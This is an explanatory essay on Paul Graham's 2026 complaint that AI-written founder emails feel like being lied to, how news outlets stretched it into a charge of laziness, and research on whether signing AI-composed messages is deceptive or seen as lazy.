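# Paul Graham's objection to AI-written emails, and whether using AI to write is lazy or dishonest

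## What Paul Graham wrote and how it was reported

On 25 May 2026 the investor and essayist Paul Graham wrote on X that company founders had begun sending him emails written by AI, and that he never knowingly reads such an email to the end. He wrote that reading one feels like being lied to. The news site Futurism then reported that Graham sees AI use as a sign of laziness and dishonesty, which is a broader claim than the one he made. Many people now have AI write the emails, applications and reports they send under their own names, so the question of whether this is lazy or dishonest affects far more people than Graham and the founders who email him. His remarks are a useful starting point because they combine several accusations and come from someone who supports AI and invests in it.

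Graham cofounded Y Combinator in 2005. It is a startup accelerator, which invests a small sum in a company at its very beginning, takes a share in return, and coaches the founders for a few months. Y Combinator has invested in more than 5,000 startups, including Reddit, DoorDash and Airbnb, according to Entrepreneur's *Here Are the Tell-Tale Signs a Startup Founder Used AI*. It funded Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, when he was 19 (Fortune, 2025). It was also an early investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Y Combinator founder Paul Graham says AI-written founder emails feel like being lied to*. Fortune (2023) reported that Graham called AI "the exact opposite of a solution in search of a problem".

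The AI at issue is the large language model (LLM), a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes in response to instructions. A model is first trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then trained further to follow instructions. It writes an email by predicting one piece at a time until the message is complete. A founder can ask for a note requesting a meeting about a battery company and have four finished paragraphs a few seconds later. Because a very large number of people use a small number of models, the same habits of phrasing turn up in messages from senders who have never met.

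Graham complained about AI-written emails, not AI-assisted ones. A text is AI-written if an LLM composed its sentences, even if a person supplied the points or approved the result, as when a founder gives ChatGPT six bullet points, then reads over the email it produces and sends it. A text is AI-assisted if a person composed the sentences and used an LLM for feedback, correction or research. For example, a founder might draft an email, ask Claude which paragraph is hard to follow, and rewrite that paragraph before sending it.

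Erich Grunewald (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*. Grunewald objects to AI-written text even when the person gave the model detailed notes and edited its output, but accepts using AI to transcribe audio, search for information, brainstorm or comment on a draft. Rewriting is harder to classify. Grunewald allows an LLM to rewrite a passage for clarity as long as a person deliberately accepts or rejects every edit, but after many such edits, few of the person's own sentences may remain. "AI-written" then seems the more accurate label, though it is hard to say exactly when the change happens.

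### The posts

Graham (2026) wrote that a lot of the emails he gets from founders are now in "a hard-hitting journalistic style", though he gave no sample. He said he knew they were written by AI "because no founder ever wrote this way before". He added that once you realise AI wrote something, "it's hard not to ignore it".

The conclusion rests on how founders' writing has changed over time. Graham has dealt with founders since at least 2005, so he knows roughly how they used to sound, and a style that was missing for twenty years and is now common needs some explanation. His colleagues have noticed a similar shift in applications to Y Combinator, in which founders describe their idea, competitors and revenue plans. Entrepreneur reports that the partner Tyler Bosmeny found applications had grown 60% longer in three years. Another partner, Pete Koomen, counted the applications that contain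 the word "wedge", startup jargon for a narrow first product that opens the way into a larger market. Their share rose from under 1% in spring 2025 to over 20% in summer 2026.

Numbers like these make it very plausible that LLMs have changed how founders write as a group. They are much weaker evidence that an LLM wrote any one email, since a founder can also pick up "wedge" from other founders. Graham's "I know" applies to every email in the style he described, which is a stronger claim than a trend can support.

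Graham then stated his objection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who copied the posts onto a blog the following day, quotes him as saying that he has "never knowingly" read to the end an email that AI wrote but that was "signed by a human". Graham added that reading one "feels like being lied to", and asked who would put up with it.

Graham's word "knowingly" allows that he may have read some AI-written emails to the end without suspecting it. His complaint covers only emails that an LLM wrote and that carry a human's name as the signature, so it would not apply to an automated assistant that wrote to him under its own name. The phrase "feels like" describes a reader's experience. Graham did not say that the founders had lied in the ordinary sense, which is to state what one believes to be false in order to make someone believe it.

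He came closer to it in another post, where he wrote that AI-written email "makes me think less of the author" because the authors "can't write well unaided (or feel they can't)" and because "they're trying to trick me". The second reason goes further than his remark about feeling lied to, since a reader can feel deceived by someone who didn't intend it, but trying to trick someone requires intent. The parenthesis in the first reason concedes that some of these founders may write perfectly well and merely lack confidence, in which case the email would show only that they underestimate their own skill.

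Business Insider (2026), in *Dear founders*, reported that a commenter asked Graham why an AI-written email should not count in a founder's favour, as a sign of being "AI native", or at home with AI tools. Graham replied with his best-known line, that having AI write for you is "not impressive" and that "any teenager can do that". Read as an answer to that question, the line is about what an investor can learn from the email. If practically anyone can produce such a message, it does not set one founder apart from another.

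Another commenter cited an April post in which Graham had celebrated what AI was doing for hard-working founders, and accused him of "cognitive dissonance". Graham answered, "You're supposed to use it, but in the right way. Like any technology." He doesn't explain what the right way is in any of the posts that these outlets quote, but the posts do show that he had no objection to founders using AI as such, and more or less expected them to use it.

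### From emails to "AI usage"

The quoted posts contain neither the word "lazy" nor any general judgment of people who use AI. Both came from the reporting. Futurism's article is the clearest example, because its headline is further from Graham's words than its body is, and its summary is further still.

Frank Landymore, in *Tech CEOs Have a Problem*, quoted Graham's sentences accurately and included the reply about the right way, but paraphrased him loosely. Landymore wrote that Graham closes AI-written pitches "on sight". Graham had written about emails, which founders also send to investors for reasons other than asking for money. He had also written that he does not finish them, so he could still read half of one before stopping. Further down, Landymore presented Graham as having decided that AI "reflects negatively on the person using it", which turned an objection to emails with a misleading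 signature into a judgement of AI and anybody who uses it.

The headline, "Even Their Closest Allies Now See AI as a Sign of Laziness and Dishonesty", went further. It referred to a group of allies, though Graham is one investor, and it did not mention the emails. "Dishonesty" is a fair label for what Graham wrote about lying and tricks, but nothing in the posts corresponds to "laziness". The closest is the line about teenagers, which is about how easy the task is, not whether the person doing it is unwilling to work. Graham's own explanation for the emails also counts against laziness. He supposed that the senders cannot write well unaided, or think they cannot, and people who get help with something they cannot do are not usually called lazy; the word better describes someone who could have written the email and did not bother.

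The last step was the one-sentence summary of Landymore's article in the site's news feed, which many people see without opening the article. It reads that Graham "says he finds AI usage a sign of laziness and dishonesty". Readers could attribute the headline's interpretation about laziness to Futurism, but the word "says" presents it as Graham's own statement. Someone who saw only the summary would reasonably conclude that he disapproves of a founder who has an LLM check a spreadsheet, and nothing he posted supports that.

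Other outlets made smaller changes. The Decoder kept close to the quotations but joined two separate posts with the words "If not", which made Graham seem to think less of anyone who fails to use AI in the right way. In the posts themselves, he thought less of people who send AI-written emails under their own names. The Decoder also brought in laziness, by citing Bingjie Liu, who led a study at Ohio State University, for the finding that AI use comes across as lazy and insincere. It then made its own inference, marked with "apparently", that Graham puts the founders among the "passengers", a term that researchers at BetterUp Labs use for people who rely on AI mainly to avoid work.

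Entrepreneur put "It Feels Like Being Lied to" in a headline about Y Combinator applications, but Graham had written the sentence about his email. The South Korean site DigitalToday said he distinguished between using AI as a work tool and using it to replace a human voice when first contacting someone. That distinction does not appear in any of the posts quoted above. It is a sensible guess at what "the right way" might mean, but it would be a mistake to treat it as his position.

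### First reactions and the charges to test

People in the technology industry who answered Graham at the time mostly took him to be talking about AI-written text, and several agreed. Business Insider quoted Nataniel Ruiz, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who found it "so true" that something "written purely by AI" is hard not to ignore. Ruiz added the word "purely", which excludes AI-assisted writing from the complaint. Blake Scholl, chief executive of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, called AI writing "usually a bad idea" and advised people to do their own writing first and then ask AI for feedback. His advice applies the distinction between AI-written and AI-assisted text, and is more specific about proper use than Graham was.

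Steven Sinofsky, who once ran the Windows business at Microsoft, was less sure that the objection would last. Sinofsky recalled handing in college work from a "letter quality" printer when such printers were new. Some professors suspected a ruse, some read the work more carefully because of how it looked, and others said to use a typewriter like everyone else. After the Macintosh arrived, people lost interest in the matter. The comparison is a reasonable warning that readers' suspicion of a new tool can pass. But a printer only changes the look of words the student chose, while Graham objected that the person who signed the email had not chosen the words.

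Graham's May posts do not contain two accusations often associated with him. The first is that using AI to write is lazy, which he does not claim there, for the reasons given above. That accusation still needs testing, because Liu's work suggests that many recipients do see AI-written emails as lazy, whatever Graham thinks. The second is that people who let AI write for them will think less, which Graham argued in a 2024 essay. In the May posts he also assumes that he can recognise an AI-written email. If he is often wrong, some of his contempt is directed at founders who wrote every word themselves.

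The charges that the posts do contain are these:

1. Signing an AI-written email is a kind of deception. The reader comes away with a false belief about who composed it ("like being lied to"), and the sender meant that to happen ("trying to trick me").
2. The sender cannot write well without help, or believes as much.
3. The email gives the reader no reason to be impressed by the sender, because using AI to write takes no ability that a teenager lacks.

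## Whether signing an AI-written message is dishonest

An email with nothing false in it is the clearest test of Graham's charge of trickery. Suppose a founder asks an LLM to write Graham a message about her battery company. The draft describes the company and its sales accurately. She reads it, agrees with all of it, signs it and sends it. If she has deceived him, it is most likely by leading him to believe that she chose the words herself.

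### Lying, misleading and withholding

In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Edwin Mahon describes the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The founder believes every sentence in her email, so none of them is a lie by that definition.

The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so an unmarried man who wears a wedding ring is not lying, though he may well be deceiving people. Signing an email is more like wearing the ring than making a statement. The founder would be lying if she added "I wrote this myself last night". She would also be lying if the LLM supplied a line such as "I've been thinking about your essay all week" and she left it in for Graham to believe, knowing it was untrue. Some writers use "lying" for any deliberate attempt to create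 a false belief. On their usage Graham's word could be literally correct, but they would need another term to distinguish the founder's email from one with invented sales figures.

Signing an AI-written email is better described as misleading. In an example Mahon borrows, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, meaning a true statement made to cause a false belief. Another of Mahon's examples is closer to the email. An academic books a hotel room as "Dr.", hoping that the staff will take the guest for a physician. The title is genuine, as the founder's name is, and the false belief is about the person rather than anything in the booking. Mahon also points out that a speaker can deceive with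 a true statement by faking an accent.

Withholding differs from both because it can leave someone ignorant without making them believe anything false. But *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. So if Graham has no opinion about who wrote the email, the founder has only left him uninformed. If he assumes that she wrote it, and she relies on that assumption, she has misled him.

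A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it hasn't deceived anyone. Graham recognised the emails he complained about as AI-written, or thought he did, so their senders had at most tried to deceive him about that. The emails that did deceive him are the ones he didn't recognise as AI-written. For the emails he complained about, "trying to trick me" is therefore a more exact description than "being lied to".

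### The argument, step by step

The case for calling the founder's email deceptive can run as follows:

1. A signed personal message conveys that the signer composed it.
2. The sender knows that this is false.
3. The sender means the reader to believe it, or accepts that the reader will.
4. So the sender deceives the reader.

The third step covers both a sender who intends the false belief and one who only foresees it, and the conclusion follows much more easily for the first. Under the traditional definition, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally. A sender who only foresees the false belief deceives only under a broader definition, such as that of Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who hold that people can also deceive by omission. Mahon gives the example of an employee who knows that the company forced out its chief executive but lets someone go on believing a news report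 that the resignation was for health reasons. Many people would call that less than candid but hesitate to call it deception.

Grunewald reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that readers and writers have an implicit contract. Readers give their attention and in return expect a text that the writer thought about and that represents the writer's own beliefs. In this view, anyone who passes on unlabeled AI-written text misleads them. But this contract concerns whether the writer did the thinking, whereas the first premise concerns who composed the text. A founder who spent a week working out her points before handing them to an LLM could reply that she kept most or all of Grunewald's contract.

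### What a name at the bottom conveys

The most direct objection to the first premise is that signing a message means taking responsibility for it, not claiming to have written it. A tenant who signs a lease accepts its terms, and nobody assumes the tenant drafted them. If signing an email works the same way, Graham can infer from the founder's signature only that she vouches for the message, which is true.

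Rhys Spence, who writes for the venture investor Brighteye, defends Graham in *When AI writing feels like lying (and when it doesn't)* but ends up close to this objection. He takes a human name under AI-written words to mean "I am telling you this and I stand behind it", and concludes that such an email misrepresents the relationship, even if its content is accurate. Yet a founder who has checked every line can truthfully say this to Graham. Her email misrepresents something only if her signature means more than Spence says it does.

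What a signature conveys depends on what readers infer from it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 people in the United States to imagine receiving an email. The four scenarios varied between personal and professional settings and between close contacts and strangers. Participants who were told nothing about AI formed almost the same impression of the sender as those who knew the sender had written the whole message. By default, they credited the sender with writing it, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

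They may not all have consciously thought "she wrote this", or even considered the question. But people can form a false belief without reasoning about it, as they might when they see a wedding ring on someone who isn't married. The larger worry is that readers may have grown more suspicious since early 2025, as Graham certainly has.

### Ghostwriters, secretaries and editors

Defenders of AI-written email often point out that important people have always signed words that others wrote. Presidents have speechwriters, and few people call them liars for it. In WORLD's *I was a ghost*, a former ghostwriter explains that a president's name on a document misleads nobody because it is well-known shorthand for final authority over a group effort. The ghostwriter thinks this is not true for the leaders of Christian ministries, who tend to be articulate ministers and whose followers do not expect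 a hidden writer, and recommends that these leaders disclose the help.

The media blogger Dan Kennedy drew a similar line between speeches and newspaper columns. Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* quotes him arguing that the role of speechwriters is well established and that a candidate at least has to say the words, but might never see a ghostwritten column. First Things' *Ghostwriter Town* is stricter, calling it dishonest to leave the real writer uncredited. It proposes asking people in Washington whether they wrote their material themselves.

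The ghostwriting comparison therefore helps the founder only if Graham reads her email the way the public reads a presidential statement. He has little reason to, because a founder with two employees does not have a speechwriter, and part of her email's appeal is that it seems to come straight from the person running the company. Secretaries are an even weaker precedent. A secretary who takes dictation does not compose the message, and when one drafts a routine reply to a supplier, nobody studies the wording for signs of the boss's character.

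Editors are a harder case because they change a writer's words and usually get no credit. In *AI is a Terrible Ghostwriter*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) recalls hiring an editor in the early 2010s to critique blog posts as an English teacher would. AI now does that job. Tunguz argues that a great editor suppresses their own voice in favour of the author's, while a ghostwriter blends the two. He thinks AI makes a good editor but a poor ghostwriter, because "everyone uses the same ghost writer".

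That remark suggests that the ghostwriting comparison leaves out the signer's voice. Bruss, in *Ghosting Authenticity*, treats capturing a client's voice as one of the distinctive skills of speechwriting. An audience that hears a well-made ghostwritten speech is wrong about who composed it but may still get a fair idea of how the speaker talks and thinks. A reader of the founder's email is also wrong about who composed it, and learns very little about how she talks and thinks. A model given her old emails could imitate her voice more closely, but her signature would be no more truthful, and Graham would find it harder to discover that she hadn't written the email.

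### Whether the convention will change

If nearly everyone has an LLM write their emails, and nearly everyone knows it, a signature will stop conveying that the signer composed the text. The standard precedent is the servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". The sentence is untrue, but it deceives nobody if both people understand it to mean that Madam does not want to see the visitor. Steven Sinofsky's story about the suspicious printer suggests that a similar convention could develop for email.

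It could, but the servant's defence has a condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the servant must believe that the visitor understands the phrase this way. One side cannot establish a convention alone. The readers Zhu and Molnar studied had not adopted the new understanding, even though many of them produced AI-written messages themselves. Graham has said publicly that he reads signatures in the old way, so a founder who has seen his posts can hardly claim that they share the new one.

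In some places the change may already have happened. In an office where everybody knows that a model drafts the weekly status reports, the first premise is false for those reports, and signing one is no more deceptive than signing a lease that someone else drafted. The transition is awkward because some recipients have adjusted and others haven't, and someone emailing a stranger can't know which kind of reader they will reach.

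### What the sender knows and intends

The objection to the second premise is that many senders sincerely regard the email as their own writing. They had the idea, gave the instructions, and used an LLM as they might use a word processor.

For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 English speakers each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. In the experiment, run in July 2022, each participant wrote one postcard unaided, edited up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose another from three AI-written versions, and accepted the last as it was. The AI was GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. When the researchers asked to whom each text should belong, participants leaned towards the AI for all three kinds of AI-written postcard. Yet most put their own names in the open author field on the upload form, and only six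 or seven of the 30 mentioned AI there for any one of those kinds.

Many people who sign AI-written text therefore do not feel that it is theirs, which supports the second premise. In a follow-up in December 2022, 96 participants picked the author from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but such a large increase suggests that many in the first group had not thought of the AI as something to enter in an author field, which makes their silence look less calculated. Nobody received the postcards, and the participants had less to lose by being open than a founder who wants a meeting.

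The same 96 people also published a text that they believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written, and 79 of them credited a human. Some explained that Sasha deserved it or might feel hurt. Most people assume that an LLM neither deserves credit nor can be hurt, so they have one less reason to acknowledge its help, but readers have the same interest in knowing about the help in both cases.

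A sender can also say that she endorsed every word. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Grunewald quotes, replies that nodding along to a text is a very different mental act from producing one. It is easy to let an approximate word pass, and a writer's own choice of words reflects sensitivities that the writer may not be aware of. This is a fair point about how much endorsement is worth, but endorsement is mostly irrelevant to the argument about deception. By endorsing the email, the founder takes responsibility for it, and she can do that while knowing that she did not compose it.

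Graham's accusation is weakest at the third premise. If the founder only wanted a clear email and never considered what he would believe about its origin, she was not trying to trick him, and the worst charge left is carelessness. A rough test is whether she would mind if he found out. One participant in Draxler and colleagues' study opposed mandatory labels because "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered" to write. Someone who keeps quiet for that reason is counting on the reader's false belief, which is misleading in the full sense. She might reply that Graham's contempt for AI-written email is unfair and that she is only protecting herself. That could excuse her, but she would still have intended to conceal the fact.

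Graham cannot tell from an email whether the founder who sent it was hiding something or gave it no thought. When he says "they're trying to trick me", he attributes to both kinds of founder an intention that only the first has.

### Why readers want to know who chose the words

A false belief can be too trivial to complain about. If Graham assumes a founder typed her email on a laptop when she used a phone, she hasn't wronged him. Why should he care more about who composed it?

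In *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, Alex Danco (2026), who writes for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses French literary theory to address the question. In 1967 the critic Roland Barthes argued that a text's meaning comes from language and other texts, so readers should stop asking what the author meant. Two years later the philosopher Michel Foucault asked why societies keep using authors' names anyway. Foucault answered that a name serves an "author function" by letting people group texts, compare them, and decide how to receive them. Danco thinks people who post software verdicts of "100% AI" under other people's writing are doing this kind of sorting, whether or not the software is reliable. According to Danco, most of them work in technology and like AI, so hostility to AI does not explain their behaviour. In Danco's view, they want texts to have authors because relating an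 idea to a person and to that person's other ideas is a large part of understanding it.

This explains well why readers object to AI-written essays and posts, but it applies poorly to email. Foucault himself says in *What Is an Author?* that a private letter has a signer but no author, just as a contract has a guarantor but no author. If scholars proved that Shakespeare did not write the sonnets, the name "Shakespeare" would work differently from then on. An ordinary name does not change in this way. When Graham learns that an LLM wrote the founder's email, her name still refers to the same woman. Foucault's remark about letters also gives some support to the view that a signature only marks who is responsible.

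Graham probably cares about the founder's wording for a more practical reason. He has to decide whether to give time or money to someone he may never have met, and the way she writes is one of the few things he can judge her by.

Spence generalizes from this by distinguishing two kinds of content. The first depends on the reader's trust, and its value lies in a particular person vouching for it. Examples are a pitch, a signed opinion, a message from a friend or a student's essay. The second requires only compliance, as with a parking app's confirmation, a museum audio guide or a notice about remaining holiday. People don't mind if an LLM wrote the parking app's emails, because they never wanted a relationship with the app. Spence advises founders to write the first kind in their own voice and use AI relentlessly for the second.

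The distinction explains why people can read AI-written text without complaint and then feel cheated by one email. It is less useful for a message such as "Can we move our call to Thursday?", which a founder signs personally but which only asks Graham to check his calendar. An LLM could write that sentence without misleading him about anything he cares about. In such cases, honesty depends on how the reader uses the wording, which a signature indicates only roughly.

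Senders may also disagree with Graham about when AI is acceptable. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to. A pitch to an investor is formal, but the founder is also asking for trust. The founder could sincerely consider AI acceptable for the pitch, while Graham does not.

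### How AI changes the reader's picture of the writer

The founder's email gave Graham a false belief about who composed it, and an experiment on political writing suggests that it may have given him many others. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each three political propositions. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Then Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek produced a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion.

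Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better than they had.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who were told nothing about AI, rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities. Even excluding cases in which the writer liked the AI version less, the AI versions changed readers' impressions of the writer on every quality. On 100-point scales, they made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 9.6 points more optimistic, and made their writing seem 23.4 points more informative. Writers also seemed better educated and richer, and the odds that a reader took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. The effect was largest for writers who came across worst on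 their own. Those whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure of themselves gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6.

When the researchers asked which changes they would accept, writers welcomed seeming clearer and disliked seeming more extreme, but they kept approving text that made them seem both. In a second experiment with 669 new writers, warnings about these effects did not reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

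The impressions also affected how much money readers gave writers. In June 2026, 802 readers each got 20 pence per round and could pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers tripled the amount passed on, and the writer could choose to send some back, so a larger gift showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers about 1.6 pence more on average. The difference was 2.5 pence where the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot, and 0.6 pence where it had changed it little.

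This evidence is a problem for the view that signing a message only means taking responsibility for it. Even if Graham can't infer from the founder's signature that she wrote the email herself, the text may make her seem more confident or better informed than her own writing would have. A conscientious sender may also find this effect hard to prevent, since the writers in the experiment were free to correct the text and mostly left it alone.

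The word "distort" needs some care, however, because Röttger and colleagues compared the impression given by a person's own paragraph with the one given by the AI's, without measuring how accurate either was. A knowledgeable founder who writes clumsily might come across more accurately with AI than without it. The participants were also writing about British politics, using models from mid-2025, and had nothing at stake. Founders who need money may edit more carefully. The participants probably did not approve the AI's text out of ignorance, since those the researchers had warned still approved it. They may have accepted the changed impression in order to get clearer prose, which is weaker evidence of dishonesty than if they had intended to change it.

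### Five messages

The central case is a founder who dictates her points and approves the text, and Spence's advice supports both sides of it. He tells founders not to let AI sign their names to claims they have not made themselves, and this founder has made all of hers. He also says that putting a pitch through a model without saying so arguably breaks the transaction. The second judgement is more convincing when the reader is someone like Graham, who treats the wording as evidence about the sender. Röttger and colleagues found that AI paragraphs built from bullet points shifted readers' ratings by about 10 points on average, almost as much as paragraphs built from only a number. If she knows he judges her by the wording and hopes he will think she wrote it, she is misleading him, though less seriously than if she had invented a customer.

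Translation is easier to defend. A founder who writes an email in Korean and has an LLM turn it into English has still composed it in every sense that matters to most readers, because she chose the order, emphasis and examples. Graham may overestimate her English, much as a faked accent would mislead him about where she comes from, but she deceives him only if she wants him to make that mistake. Grunewald finds translation acceptable but thinks it better to mention it. Grunewald does object when people who find English hard have an LLM draft the message in English for them. Recipients seem to make a similar distinction. In an experiment on apologies that Zhu and Molnar describe, AI did less damage when the sender had used it only to translate or correct grammar.

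If the founder only uses AI to check her grammar, the argument's second premise is false, because she did compose the email. Her signature therefore conveys nothing false. The case is less clear if she asks the model to "improve" the text and accepts all the changes at once. In Röttger and colleagues' study, asking a model to improve a writer's own full paragraph still moved readers' ratings by about 6 points on average.

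The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, describes a much worse kind of email. Someone tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of tasks unaided, to find 500 writers and video makers, write each of them a customised message, and send the messages from that person's account. The emails link the sender's project to the recipient's work, often to something obscure. Sloan calls them "fundamentally dishonest", and they fit the definitions of dishonesty because the recipient comes to believe that the sender knows and admires the work, when the sender may never have heard of it.

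The sender may not be lying under the traditional definition, because someone who never read the messages has no belief about the particular sentences in them. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, does cover such cases. It includes anyone who intentionally causes a false belief without believing it to be true, such as a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe and persuades someone that it is. Sloan doesn't object to unsolicited email in itself and asks only that it be "sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal". A plain announcement to 500 people, which an LLM might well have written, would meet that standard.

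A condolence note contains hardly any facts, so its value depends almost entirely on where it came from. Printed sympathy cards don't deceive anyone, because the recipient knows that the sender did not write the verse and that only the signature, and perhaps a handwritten line, is personal. An unlabelled AI-written note is more like a verse copied onto blank paper and passed off as one's own, because the bereaved person believes that a friend spent time thinking about the person who died. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The friend's grief may be real, and the friend may have used an LLM out of fear of saying the wrong thing. Even then, the note misleads the reader about the time spent finding the words, which may be what the reader would have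 valued most.

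## Whether using AI is a sign of laziness

Laziness is a separate charge from dishonesty, because a writer who discloses using AI can still seem lazy. If a friend added "ChatGPT wrote this" to a condolence note, the note would deceive nobody, but the bereaved person might still feel that the friend couldn't be bothered. Graham's May posts don't accuse people who use AI of laziness, but researchers have found that many other people do.

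### Laziness, efficiency and carelessness

Laziness, as a fault, means avoiding effort that one owes. A student who has an LLM do the homework is lazy because the teacher assigned it as practice and does not need the answers. Efficiency means avoiding effort that nobody needs, as when an accountant adds up a column with a spreadsheet instead of by hand. Carelessness means not checking the result. Even a hard worker can be careless, for instance by spending a whole day on a proposal and then sending it with another client's name on the cover.

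The student and the accountant both save themselves work, so the saving alone can't show that either is lazy. For the founder who has an LLM write her email to Graham, the accusation needs four steps:

1. The founder had an LLM write the email.
2. This saved her effort.
3. She owed that effort to Graham.
4. So she avoided effort that she owed, which is lazy.

People who make the accusation rarely state the third step, and it is the hardest to defend. Graham did not set the founder an exercise, and he isn't paying her by the hour. The best argument for the step is that an email to a stranger asks for his time, and it seems rude to ask someone to spend five minutes reading what took ten seconds to produce. That is a fair complaint about the 500 customised messages Robin Sloan described, whose sender spent no time on any one recipient. It is less fair to a founder who spent an hour working out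 what to ask and used the LLM only to write the sentences. Graham might even prefer that she spend the time she saved with customers.

People can also form a poor impression of someone who owed nobody any effort. Dataversity's *How Does the Use of AI Impact People's Perceptions of You?* gives the example of a calculator. Most people wouldn't judge someone for using one to multiply 153 by 88, but they might wonder about someone who needed one to multiply 153 by 10. An observer who calls the second person lazy is probably reacting to a lack of skill, or to a habit of seeking help too soon.

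### Ratings of imaginary employees

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested how people expect others to judge them for using AI at work, and whether others do judge them that way. They recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance (preregistration), then ran four experiments with 4,439 participants.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined completing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or a dashboard, an ordinary program for displaying data. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

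The second experiment suggests that they were right to worry. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, reports that 1,215 participants read short descriptions of an employee who had help from AI, help from a coworker, or no help. They rated the AI user as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than either of the others. The 384 versions of the description varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, but the lower ratings did not depend on any of these. Participants rated the AI user lower even than the employee who had help from a coworker, so they seem to assume that AI does more of the work than a colleague would.

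The differences were not enormous. The chart of effects on Reif and colleagues' 2024 poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, runs from minus one to plus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. Even if two groups' average ratings differ by a full standard deviation, the ratings typically overlap by about 60%. Many participants must therefore have rated the AI user as highly as others rated the employee who worked alone.

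For the third experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well their candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who never used it, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user. The managers who didn't use AI may have feared hiring someone lazy or incompetent, but managers may also have trusted people who work the way they do.

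The last experiment is the closest to Graham's situation, and its result weakens the case for citing this research against AI-written email. In it, 1,006 people assessed candidates for manual work, such as writing notes by hand, or for digital work, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI, and others used older tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to see the AI users as lazy, and therefore as a poor fit for the job, especially if the work was manual. When the work was digital and clearly suited to AI, this disadvantage disappeared, and AI users even seemed a slightly better fit.

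Participants in that experiment, however, took the position of an employer who wants many personalised emails sent, and they did not have to read the emails. An employer may call it efficient to produce 200 of them in a morning, while a recipient who believed one was personal may call it lazy. Both are judging the same effort, but they disagree about whether the sender owed the recipient more.

The Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that the bias disappears when the evaluator uses AI frequently. Reif also told Dolan that the participants were reporting first impressions of a stranger, and that the effect may be weaker for a colleague with a reputation for hard work. A founder emailing an investor they don't know would benefit little from this, because the investor also has only a first impression.

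### Messages between friends

The third step of the accusation is much easier to defend when the recipient is a friend. In Bingjie Liu's study, which The Decoder cited in its article about Graham, 208 people read about an imaginary close friend who offered them support, gave them advice or wished them a happy birthday. The friend wrote the message alone, with AI, or with help from another person. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that participants thought the friend who used AI had put in less effort. They were also less satisfied with that friendship and less certain about it.

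Getting help from another person did similar damage. The university's notice *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) states that human help and AI help did not differ significantly in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or appropriateness. The study had only about 23 people for each combination of message and help, so Liu could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that people object more to getting outside help than to the use of AI. It differs from the second experiment by Reif and colleagues, in which help from a coworker did an employee less damage than help from AI. This may be because asking a colleague for help is an ordinary part of many jobs, while a birthday card to a friend loses much of its value if you ask someone else what to write.

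Liu's participants judged effort, and "less effort" is milder than "lazy", the word The Decoder used. Other researchers asked about laziness directly. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the United Kingdom, covering tasks from computer code to love letters and wedding vows. Participants judged AI users most harshly for personal messages, seeing them as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the user finished the message personally, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it. It is hard to say that such a user avoided effort they owed, so participants apparently used "lazy" in a broader sense.

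They may also have meant it as a moral criticism. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies, with 1,219 participants in three countries, in which people judged AI users to have worse moral characters. It attributes this judgement to how little effort the users seemed to have made.

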